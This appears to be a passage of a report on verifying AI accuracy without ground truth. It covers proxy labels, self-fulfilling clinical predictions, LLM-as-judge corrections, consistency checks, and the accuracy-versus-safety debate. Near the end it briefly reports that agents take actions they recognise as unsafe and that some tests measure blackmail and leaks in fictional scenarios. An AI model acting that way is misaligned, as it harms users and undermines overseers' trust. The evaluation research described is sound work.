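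The developer may also want to know whether her program is as good as a pathologist. The pathologists each dissented in ten cases on average, so they too matched the majority 90% of the time. Unlike the program, though, each pathologist helped decide the majority they were compared with. A fourth pathologist, whose vote didn't count toward the majority, would probably have matched it less than 90% of the time, so the comparison makes the program look worse than it is.

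Others can measure how much the pathologists disagreed only if the developer publishes each pathologist's answers, not just the majority label. The consensus recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* include documenting who chose the labels and how they produced them, and adding a warning when the labels depended on individual discretion.

Experts can also agree and all be wrong. If doctors tend to overlook a disease in women, their records will contain too few women with the disease, and a program that overlooks the same women will score well against those records. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls this kind of bias "fundamentally unobservable" from observational data alone. The records would look the same if the disease really were rarer in women, so researchers may need a separate experiment to tell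 which is true.

There is usually a fact about whether a biopsied patient has cancer, even if experts cannot agree on it. This is less clear for hate speech. Two moderators may disagree about whether a joke is hate speech even though they know everything relevant about who posted it and why. If a platform says that its moderation software is 95% accurate, it means that the software agreed with whoever labelled the test posts 95% of the time. A user who rejects the labellers' standard has no reason to treat that figure as evidence that the software's decisions are right.

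### Only a proxy is on record

Sometimes a fact exists but nobody has recorded it, so developers use something related, called a proxy. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* gives the example of using the cost of people's health care to estimate how much care they need. Hospitals and insurers know what they spent on each patient, but it is much harder to find out how ill each patient is.

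Costs make people who receive too little care look healthier than they are. Imagine two groups of 1,000 people, each with 200 who are seriously ill. In group A, 160 of the ill people receive expensive treatment. In group B, where doctors are harder to reach, only 100 do. Nobody else has high costs. A program predicts perfectly who will have high costs, and an insurer offers extra support to the people it flags:

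| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill people | 200 | 200 |
| People with high costs, all flagged | 160 | 100 |
| Accuracy at predicting high costs | 100% | 100% |
| Share of seriously ill people flagged | 80% | 50% |

The developer can truthfully report that the program is 100% accurate in both groups, although it fails to flag half of the ill people in group B. She cannot fix this by making it better at predicting costs. A less accurate program might do more good, if its mistakes included flagging some ill people with low costs.

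Schubert and colleagues warn that accurately predicting a proxy that depends on access to care can still lead to biased decisions. They cite a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations.

Some proxies are good enough. Doctors diagnose heart attacks partly by measuring troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and few people would object to a program that learned from troponin results. A proxy is most dangerous when its errors follow a pattern that the program can learn. Random labelling mistakes by clerks would lower the program's measured accuracy because it could not predict them. But if costs are consistently too low for people who live far from a hospital, the program can learn that pattern, and its measured accuracy will rise.

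### The prediction changes the outcome

Performative prediction is prediction that changes the outcome it predicts. In "Performative Prediction", Perdomo and colleagues studied models that developers repeatedly update after people have used the previous version. They asked when a model's performance stabilises or reaches its best possible level.

Acting on a prediction can stop it from coming true. If doctors treat everyone a program flags as likely to have a heart attack, and the treatment works, many of the flagged people will stay healthy and look like false alarms. Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. Suppose a hospital treats everyone with a certain cancer, and a program predicts that 100 of the patients will die. With treatment, 50 of them survive, so the program is right about only 50%. The hospital then stops treating such patients because it considers treatment futile.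 Of the next 100 similar patients, only ten survive. The program's accuracy has risen from 50% to 90% because 40 patients died who would have survived with treatment.

This can happen even if nobody intends it and the program does not aim to make its predictions come true. The hospital's new records also contain no evidence of the mistake, because the group no longer receives treatment and nobody can see how many would have survived with it.

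*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which sensible people could make such a decision. A medical centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because the side effects are unpleasant. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so the centre reserves radiotherapy for them, assuming the side effects are easier to justify for people with more time left. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited and kept it for those who did not. The survival gap between the two groups widens, and the model still separates them well.

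Doctors already use some scores in a similar way. In small cell lung cancer, for example, they use the Manchester score to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. This is reasonable if treatment does not help those patients, but a score can accurately predict who will die without showing whether treatment would help them.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also worked out what a change in AUROC means after a hospital starts using a model. In their simplified setting, the model divides patients into two groups, and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one:

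| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor outlook | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor outlook | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The bottom row describes a hospital that starts treating its high-risk patients. If the treatment works, their outcomes become more like those of the low-risk patients, so the model separates the two groups less well and its AUROC falls. A hospital that dropped the model for that reason would be removing something that helped. Most real hospitals already treat some patients and not others before they introduce a model, so they can't simply look up the answer in this table, but they also can't assume that a higher AUROC is good news.

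Van Amsterdam and colleagues think this possibility could help explain results like the low AUROC that University of Michigan researchers found for Epic's first sepsis model. If alerts led doctors to prevent some cases, the model would look less accurate than it was. Epic's different definition of sepsis is another possible explanation.

Calibration has a similar problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, the model has not changed patients' outcomes. Either the hospital treats the same people as before, or the treatment has no effect on those whose treatment changed.

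In the example with 100 patients, a well-calibrated program would have given each a 50% chance of survival. Once the hospital stops treating them, only 10% survive, which should alert someone to a problem. But a developer might mistake this for ordinary drift and retrain the program on the new records. The updated program would be well calibrated again, but it would give similar patients a 10% chance of survival, making the treatment look even more futile.

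Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore want hospitals to monitor changes in treatment and in patients' health, not just the accuracy of predictions. They think the best test is a trial that gives randomly selected care-givers access to the model and compares their patients with those of other care-givers.

### Nobody is able to check the answer

A CSIRO scientist told Sanderson and colleagues that when a model emulates an existing process, experts have to judge how close its predictions come to that process. This works if the experts understand the process well, but is less helpful if the model answers a question that is too difficult for them.

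Suppose a company asks a language model to find every security flaw in ten million lines of code. The model reports 40 flaws, and engineers confirm 38 of them by showing that an attacker could exploit them. The company now knows that 95% of the reported flaws are real, but not whether the rest of the code is safe, because no engineer can search that much code as thoroughly as the model did. The engineers' results would be the same whether the model missed two flaws, which would make its sensitivity 95%, or 38, which would make it only 50%.

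Sometimes people can judge an answer, but not reliably. Suppose a model writes 100 long technical reports and 20 contain a serious error. Reviewers notice half of the errors, so they approve 90 reports and record an accuracy of 90%, although the real figure is 80%. If the developer then trains the model and this removes only the errors the reviewers noticed, they will approve all of the next 100 reports, ten of which will still be wrong. The model has improved, but the reviewers no longer have any sign that it makes mistakes.

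Testers can instead ask the model questions whose answers they already know. If it gets 95% of them right, that is some evidence that it is also good at questions nobody can check. But the questions nobody can check are probably harder, and whatever prevents people from checking an answer may also cause the model to get it wrong.

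## What can be verified without ground truth?

A developer who cannot check an answer directly can still compare it with other evidence, such as a second opinion, a small sample that experts have checked, or the system's own answers to related questions. How much she learns about accuracy depends on her assumptions, most commonly that two sources do not make the same mistakes.

### Agreement with an imperfect reference

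The simplest method is to count how often a model agrees with a reference that is usually right, such as an older test or a panel of doctors. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on yes-or-no questions and the reference is 90% accurate. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, they agree 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10). If the model errs only on questions that the reference also gets wrong, they agree 95% of the time.

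A perfect model would agree with this reference only 90% of the time, so a model that shares the reference's mistakes can score higher.

If the errors are independent and the tester knows how accurate the reference is, she can work backwards:

model accuracy = (agreement + reference accuracy − 1) ÷ (2 × reference accuracy − 1)

If the model's errors are independent of the reference's, 86% agreement implies an accuracy of 0.76 ÷ 0.80, or 95%. Without independence, it is compatible with any accuracy from 76% to 96%. At 76%, the model makes all of the reference's mistakes and adds others.

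### Estimating the accuracy of several raters

Testers often don't know how accurate the reference is either. Latent-class models can estimate the accuracy of several raters from their answers alone, a use that goes back at least to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. In the simplest case, there are three raters with independent errors, and each is as accurate when the true answer is "yes" as when it is "no". Let m be 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect rater. For any two raters,

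2 × agreement − 1 = m of the one × m of the other

Suppose A and B agree on 86% of questions, A and C on 77%, and B and C on 74%. The three products are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48, so

m² for A = 0.72 × 0.54 ÷ 0.48 = 0.81

A's m is 0.9, so A is 95% accurate. The same calculation gives 90% for B and 80% for C. The tester must also assume that the raters do better than guessing, because raters with accuracies of 5%, 10% and 20% would agree just as often.

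The full method lets a rater's error rate depend on the true answer. It estimates how likely each possible answer is to be true, giving more weight to reliable raters, then uses those estimates to recalculate each rater's reliability. It repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied this to two language models that classified code comments. Answers from only two raters aren't enough to determine how accurate each one is, so the researchers started the process from 400 human labels.

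The method can fail badly when raters share errors. Suppose A and B are copies of one model that is 80% accurate, and C is a different model that is 90% accurate. A and B always agree, and each agrees with C 74% of the time. The formula then estimates an accuracy of 100% for A and B and 74% for C, which ranks the most accurate rater last.

Language models are especially likely to share errors. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that they learn from overlapping texts and sometimes from each other's output. It concludes that, without independence, the answers of several models can only narrow accuracy down to a range. Asking one model several times doesn't solve the problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlations between repeated answers to the same item for every model and prompt it examined.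 A simple latent-class model treats these answers as independent, so its estimates are biased and too confident. The paper corrects for this by adding a parameter for the correlation.

Pan and colleagues give a similar warning about AI agents built on the same model. If three agents each miss 10% of faults, all three miss the same fault 0.1% of the time when their errors are independent, but up to 10% of the time when they are not, so a unanimous vote is weak evidence. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that vote entropy, a common measure of disagreement on a panel of AI judges, is zero whenever the judges all agree, whether they are right or wrong.

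### Correcting an AI judge with a small checked sample

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, because people can't read them all. The share of answers that the judge passes is usually a biased estimate of accuracy. If a judge passes 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, it will pass 84% of the answers from a model that is 80% accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites research in which judges' accuracy ranged from near chance to around 80%.

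Prediction-powered inference corrects this bias with a small sample that people have checked:

corrected accuracy = judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's overstatement in the checked sample

Suppose a judge passes 90% of 10,000 answers, and experts check a random 200 by hand. The judge passed 184 of the 200 (92%), but the experts passed only 172 (86%). The judge therefore overstates accuracy by 6 points, and subtracting this from 90% gives a corrected estimate of 84%. This is lower than the experts' 86% because the judge passed more of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to be slightly easier.

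*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corrected estimate is unbiased, even for small samples, and gives its variance:

variance = p × (1 − p) ÷ n + v ÷ m

Here p is the judge's pass rate, n the number of answers it graded, m the number that experts checked, and v the variance of the differences between the judge's grades and the experts'. If the judge wrongly passed 15 of the 200 answers the experts checked and wrongly failed three, the 95% margin is about four points on either side, compared with about five using the expert checks alone. Without the judge, the experts would have to check roughly 300 answers to get a four-point margin. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of expert checks, so having the judge grade another million answers would hardly reduce it.

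The checked answers must be a random sample of the answers the estimate is about. If experts check last month's answers and users have since started asking harder questions, the correction may be wrong. The correction also assumes that the experts' verdicts are right. A poor judge can make the estimate less precise than the hand-checks alone, as it would here if it misgraded 40 of the 200. A refinement called PPI++ reduces this risk by giving the judge less weight when its grades add little information. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports earlier findings that prediction-powered inference works poorly with very few labels, and sets a minimum of 15 for its own software.

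An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it passes) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it fails):

corrected accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Measuring these two figures on one model and reusing them for another can make a comparison less accurate. Suppose models A and B are both 80% accurate, and the judge passes 95% of correct answers from either. It fails 60% of A's wrong answers but only 30% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes sound more plausible. The pass rates are then 84% for A and 90% for B. If the developer corrects both pass rates with the figures measured on A, she gets 80% for A and 91% for B, which widens a false gap of six points to 11.

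Fiedler found similar problems with two real models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on exam questions with known answers. In mathematics, their true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but under the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, they differed by 4.6 points in the opposite direction. In biology, the formula's denominator, which is zero when a judge's verdicts are unrelated to correctness, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Reusing one model's figures for the other gave a confident result in favour of the less accurate model. Fiedler recommends checking the judge on each model before sharing a correction between them, though this takes some of the labour that sharing would save.

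### Consistency checks

Contradictions can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answer. If a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 55% chance of not happening, the forecasts add up to 115% instead of 100%. At least one of them must be off by 7.5 points or more, although the tester can't tell which.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this idea into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The tester finds questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, asks the model each one separately, and looks for answers that violate the relation. For example, Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup can't be higher than its chance of surviving the group stage. The relation must always hold, so a check can give a false result if two supposed paraphrases of a question mean slightly different things.

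The method can find mistakes in systems that are better than any human. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, on 200,000 positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. In 0.6% of them, doing so changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). A search designed to find large failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling. In another test, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, made bail decisions about 1,560 suspects. It denied bail to 78 of them but would have granted it if their criminal records had been worse.

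*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures inconsistency as the profit someone could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite a 55% chance, and a bet pays $1 if it wins. A trader who sells half a bet on each at those prices collects 57.5 cents, pays out 50 cents whatever happens, and keeps 7.5 cents. A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book. At least one of the two forecasts must also be wrong by at least 7.5 percentage points. In general, for any set of related forecasts, the largest profit a trader can guarantee per full bet equals the smallest that their worst error could be.

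Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about next-day stock returns. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model's forecasts was about 100 times as high for the least consistent model as for the most consistent one, while accuracy differed little, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. Still, the more consistent models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

Not every check is equally informative. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, compared models' inconsistency on ten checks with their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate:

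| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) is possible, given P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Part of the correlation exists because stronger models tend to do better at both tasks. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%, so the table covers a limited range of forecasters.

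A consistent system can still be wrong. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the checks on opposites and paraphrases. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster that is certain all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%, a prediction that is consistent but absurd.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) found a milder version of this in current models, using problems with known probabilities. In one type of problem, a model estimates how likely a claim is to be true. In separate questions, it estimates how likely the source is to be careful, and how likely the claim is to be true if the source is careful and if it is careless. The direct answer should equal the average of the last two answers, weighted by how likely the source is to be careful or careless. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the most consistent of the seven models, the two differed by only 1.5 percentage points on average. But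 measured in log-odds, its direct answers were about four times as far from the correct probabilities as from its weighted averages. On the log-odds scale, a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%.

Inconsistency was still a useful warning sign. In all seven models, very inconsistent answers had 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of consistent ones. Potash notes that some of this is inevitable, because two answers far apart can't both be close to the truth. The comparison is also weak for the best models. GPT-6.1 Sol gave only two very inconsistent answers.

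Making a system more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular consistency checks, it did better on those checks, but neither its performance on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts from a GPT-5.1-based forecaster and revise them together. This reduced inconsistency by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. A language model without this training removed every inconsistency they measured but made the Brier score 4% worse. The trained model had learned partly from the outcomes of past events, so its greater accuracy is not evidence that consistency alone improves accuracy.

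### Estimating accuracy on unlabelled data

A hospital that starts using a program on new patients may have thousands of predictions and no confirmed diagnoses. If the program is well calibrated, its average confidence estimates its accuracy. For example, if such a program has an average confidence of 85% on 1,000 scans, it should be correct on about 850 of them.

Estimating accuracy from a program's average confidence fails if the program is overconfident on new patients, and the average can hide an error about a rare condition. Suppose a program calls 980 moles harmless with 99% confidence and is right about 99% of them. It calls another 20 moles melanomas with 90% confidence, but only 12 of them are. Its average confidence is 98.8% and its accuracy is 98.2%, so the overall estimate is only 0.6 points too high, while the estimate for the melanoma calls is 90% when their accuracy is 60%.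 Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, address this by adjusting confidence separately for each class, which also lets them estimate metrics other than accuracy.

Another method reweights old test results to resemble the new population. If a program is 95% accurate for younger patients and 80% accurate for older ones, it should be 83% accurate at a clinic where four in five patients are older. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that such methods commonly assume that the mix of patients has changed but the relationship between their characteristics and the outcome has not. If a new disease causes the same symptoms as an old one, the true accuracy could be far below 83%, and reweighting would not reveal it.

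Developers can also compare the answers of several models. If two versions of a model agree on 95% of old scans but only 80% of new ones, at least one is making more mistakes, unless both were often wrong together before. High agreement doesn't prove that both are accurate, because they may have learned the same misleading pattern. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises existing methods for taking all their evidence from the model under test, which becomes less reliable as the new data differ more from the old. It proposes comparing that model with a separate general-purpose one, which helps only if the two don't make the same errors.

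### Scoring forecasters before the outcome

Researchers may want to reward accurate forecasts about 2040 long before then. One solution is to score each forecaster against a stand-in for the outcome. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a version in which the stand-in is the average forecast, moved somewhat closer to 0% or 100%. The scores reflect accuracy if the stand-in is unbiased.

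Surrogate scoring allows the stand-in to be wrong, as long as its error rate is known. If the stand-in is wrong with probability e, whether or not the event happens,

surrogate score = [(1 − e) × score if the stand-in is right − e × score if it is wrong] ÷ (1 − 2e)

Suppose someone forecasts a 90% chance of an event. Her Brier score would be 0.01 if the event happened and 0.81 if it didn't. If researchers instead use a stand-in for the outcome that is wrong 20% of the time, she gets −0.26 if the stand-in is "yes" and 1.08 if it is "no". Neither score means much alone, but if the event happens, the stand-in will be "yes" 80% of the time, so her expected score is 0.01, the same as if the researchers had known the outcome.

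*Replication Markets* (2020) tested surrogate scoring on forecasts of whether scientific findings would replicate, since researchers can repeat only a small fraction of studies. Surrogate scoring uses the participants' own forecasts to estimate a stand-in for the true outcome, along with the stand-in's error rates. If most participants share a false belief, the stand-in will probably be wrong too, and the few who know better will get poor scores.

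Another approach, reciprocal scoring, pays people for predicting what a separate group of skilled forecasters will say. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which people paid this way spent as much time and consulted as many sources as people paid for being right. However, skilled forecasters may be better at colluding, and a participant who thinks the other group is wrong has no financial reason to say so.

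### Randomised trials of decisions

A hospital can find out whether a program helps patients without scoring any of its predictions. It can randomly assign patients or wards to care with or without the program and compare their outcomes. The comparison can use outcomes that doctors rarely dispute, such as death, instead of diagnoses they may dispute, such as sepsis. The MASAI trial of breast cancer screening used random assignment to compare interval cancers.

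Apart from the use of the program, the two groups must differ only by chance, and researchers must record outcomes the same way for both. The comparison can also fail if one group affects the other. A doctor who learns from the program's alerts on one ward may start treating patients differently on a ward without the program, which would hide some of the benefit.

Trials often need to be large. If 5% of patients die without the program and 4.5% die with it, researchers need about 28,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the time they finish, the developer may have replaced the program. If they find no benefit, they would need separate measurements of accuracy and of doctors' behaviour to know whether the predictions were wrong, the doctors ignored them, or the treatment didn't work.

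One of the CSIRO scientists interviewed by Sanderson and colleagues suggested an easier method, comparing what happens when users follow a system's advice with what happens when they override it. But users may override the advice mainly in difficult cases, which would make overriding look harmful even if it was the right decision every time.

Randomising some decisions can also provide missing ground truth. The lender in the earlier example refused 400 of 1,000 applicants and could say only that its accuracy was between 54% and 94%. Suppose it approves 100 of the 400 at random, and 60 of them default. The lender can then estimate that about 240 of the 400 would have defaulted, which puts its accuracy at 78%, with a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 82%. To learn this, the lender has to make 60 bad loans, and 40 people get loans it would have wrongly refused.

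## Is accuracy in general-purpose AI a safety property or a capability?

A lender's program makes one kind of prediction, so people can work out the consequences of its errors. A general-purpose model answers questions on almost any subject, including medicine, tax and chemistry, for almost anyone. More accurate answers about chemistry can help a pharmacist avoid a dangerous combination of drugs or help a poisoner find one. Researchers disagree about whether developers should count more accurate answers as progress in safety or only as progress in capability, meaning general ability.

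### The two positions

People who consider accuracy a safety property can point to problems false answers have already caused. Pan and colleagues cite an Air Canada chatbot that gave wrong information about bereavement fares, and a Deloitte Australia report for the government that contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation. Rabanser and colleagues add a New York City government chatbot that gave illegal business advice. They also cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people around the world, whose most frequent concern about AI was unreliability, including hallucinations and the burden of checking for them. The study measured people's concerns rather than actual harm. Still, if safety means freedom from unacceptable harm, a chatbot that gives fewer false answers about law or medicine is safer for the people who rely on it.

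The argument for calling accuracy a capability is that developers would improve it anyway. Companies train larger models because customers want better answers, and fewer false statements are a by-product. If that counts as safety work, so does nearly all AI research, and a company can claim to be investing in safety without changing its plans. A more accurate model is also more useful to people who want to do harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) observes that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, because GPT-2 could not help anyone design a weapon.

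The two sides are partly answering different questions. Suppose a new model gives half as many false answers about medicines, which prevents 1,000 injuries a year, but is also slightly better at helping terrorists make a poison. A hospital choosing a chatbot has good reason to call the new model safer, but a government deciding whether to allow its release has to weigh the 1,000 prevented injuries against a small chance of thousands of deaths.

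### Comparing safety scores with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace verbal arguments about what counts as safety with a measurement. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores on which the models differed most. This sum served as each model's capability score and captured about 71% of the variation in the test results. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the models' scores on each safety benchmark, where higher scores always meant safer.

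As a yardstick, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. These are some of their results:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
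| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists known tricks for getting harmful answers | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. Of these, TruthfulQA matters most to the dispute about accuracy, because researchers often use its 817 questions to measure truthfulness. A company could raise its score by training a larger model and then advertise the result as a safety improvement. But more capable models also knew more that could help someone make a weapon. Ren and colleagues conclude that AI does not necessarily become safer as it becomes more capable, even though some safety properties improve.

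The choice of metric can decide the result. Across language models, better Brier scores went with higher accuracy almost perfectly (0.96), while a purer measure of calibration, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The reason is that the Brier score has two parts. For answers that a model gives with confidence c and gets right with frequency a,

Brier score = (a − c)² + a × (1 − a)

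Only part of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and always 99% confident is overconfident, but it gets a better (lower) score of about 0.10. A developer who reports an improved Brier score as improved calibration may have improved only accuracy.

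Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers focus on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow. They say developers should claim safety progress only when a technique improves safety more than it improves everything else.

This is good advice about where to spend research money, but a high correlation does not show that a property is irrelevant to safety. Newer cars tend to have both better engines and better brakes, and brakes are still a safety feature. Ren and colleagues accept that the correlation suggests the property will improve without special effort. They also point out that a low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good. A benchmark with random scores would have a correlation near zero.

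### Later tests of the benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader version of this comparison with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, eight of which they later excluded. They checked whether benchmarks that supposedly measure the same thing rank models in the same order. Capability benchmarks mostly did, but many safety benchmarks did not. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to other tests of the same concept. On privacy and unsafe behaviour, more capable models tended to do worse.

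A benchmark designed to measure bias can also measure reasoning. In one question from the bias benchmark BBQ, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased one that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. They also found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

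Their study also raises a problem for the method in *Safetywashing*. Two benchmarks were more likely to rank models alike if they shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by another language model, and format predicted the similarity better than subject did. Most of the capability tests that Ren and colleagues used are multiple-choice, as is the version of TruthfulQA they scored, so part of the correlation between them may come from the shared format. Format cannot explain all of it, because a language model grades MT-Bench and its correlation was nearly as high.

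Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied benchmarks for agents using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks models to decide which records of agents' actions are unsafe. Models' scores on its official metric, F1, correlated at 0.76 with their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the share of harmless records they correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16. Whether R-Judge appears to test knowledge therefore depends on the metric. F1 is also easy to game, because a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 and beat five of the 21 models.

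The correlation between a benchmark and capability can also depend on how many models are tested. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between MMLU scores and recognising harmless records across nine models, but only 0.16 across 20. With only a few models, it is easy to conclude wrongly that a benchmark is independent of capability or merely duplicates it.

Their most interesting result is that models with more knowledge were better at completing customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The study is a preprint, and the researchers ran each model once per benchmark, so neither figure is precise. But the opposite signs make it hard to treat knowledge as a general measure of safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, reports similar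 preliminary evidence that more capable agents can be easier to attack or more prone to misbehave. It also notes that agents often recognise an action as unsafe and take it anyway, in which case accurate prediction does not prevent harm.

### Accurate agents that are not dependable

An agent may also be able to do a task and still fail at it on some attempts. Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure this inconsistency separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tests used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web browsing and handling files, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had no known errors.

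For the five runs of each task, the researchers turned down the randomness in the models' output where possible. They then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats. After each task they had the agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and a language model checked the record for broken rules. This gave them 12 metrics in four groups:

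| Group | What the metrics cover | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, kinds of action, order of actions and cost | Outcomes often differ between runs, and agents choose similar actions in a varying order |
| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy survives tool failures, format changes and rewording | Most agents cope with failures and format changes, but rewording still throws many off |
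| Predictability (3) | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score | Calibration has improved clearly, while discrimination has improved only on the airline tasks |
| Safety (2) | How often agents break rules, and how serious the violations are | The newest models break rules much less often |

The overall reliability score, which rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still score well. Their separate safety score has a milder form of the same problem. It multiplies how often an agent breaks rules by how serious the violations are and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that commits moderate violations (weighted 0.5) in 10% of tasks therefore scores 0.95, the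 same as one that commits the most serious violations (weighted 1) in 5%.

Some of the rules are about accuracy, so the improvement in following rules doesn't necessarily show that capable models are becoming safer in a way that goes beyond accuracy. On GAIA, stating false information as fact counts as a violation, and the most common violation on the airline tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount. An agent that got better at arithmetic would break fewer rules. In these cases the two sides of the dispute are describing the same event, since a wrong refund is both an inaccurate answer and a harm to someone.

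Unlike accuracy, consistency did not reliably improve as models became more capable. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models can do a task in more ways and vary in which one they use each time. By the standard in *Safetywashing*, this makes consistency a better target for safety research than accuracy.

Two agents with the same accuracy, if it is below 100%, can differ in whether they fail on tasks that a user can identify in advance. Critics can object that measuring consistency and calibration separately from accuracy will become unnecessary, because an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and is perfectly calibrated if it is always certain. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at 100% accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder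 tasks.

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. For an agent that is 80% accurate, it can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. The range narrows to 0.81 to 1 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 to 1 at 99%. So the objection gets stronger as agents improve, and at high accuracy a separate consistency score adds little. The remaining failures can still be harmful. An agent that handles a million bookings at 99% accuracy gets 10,000 wrong, and the consistency score does not distinguish a misspelt name from a deleted account.

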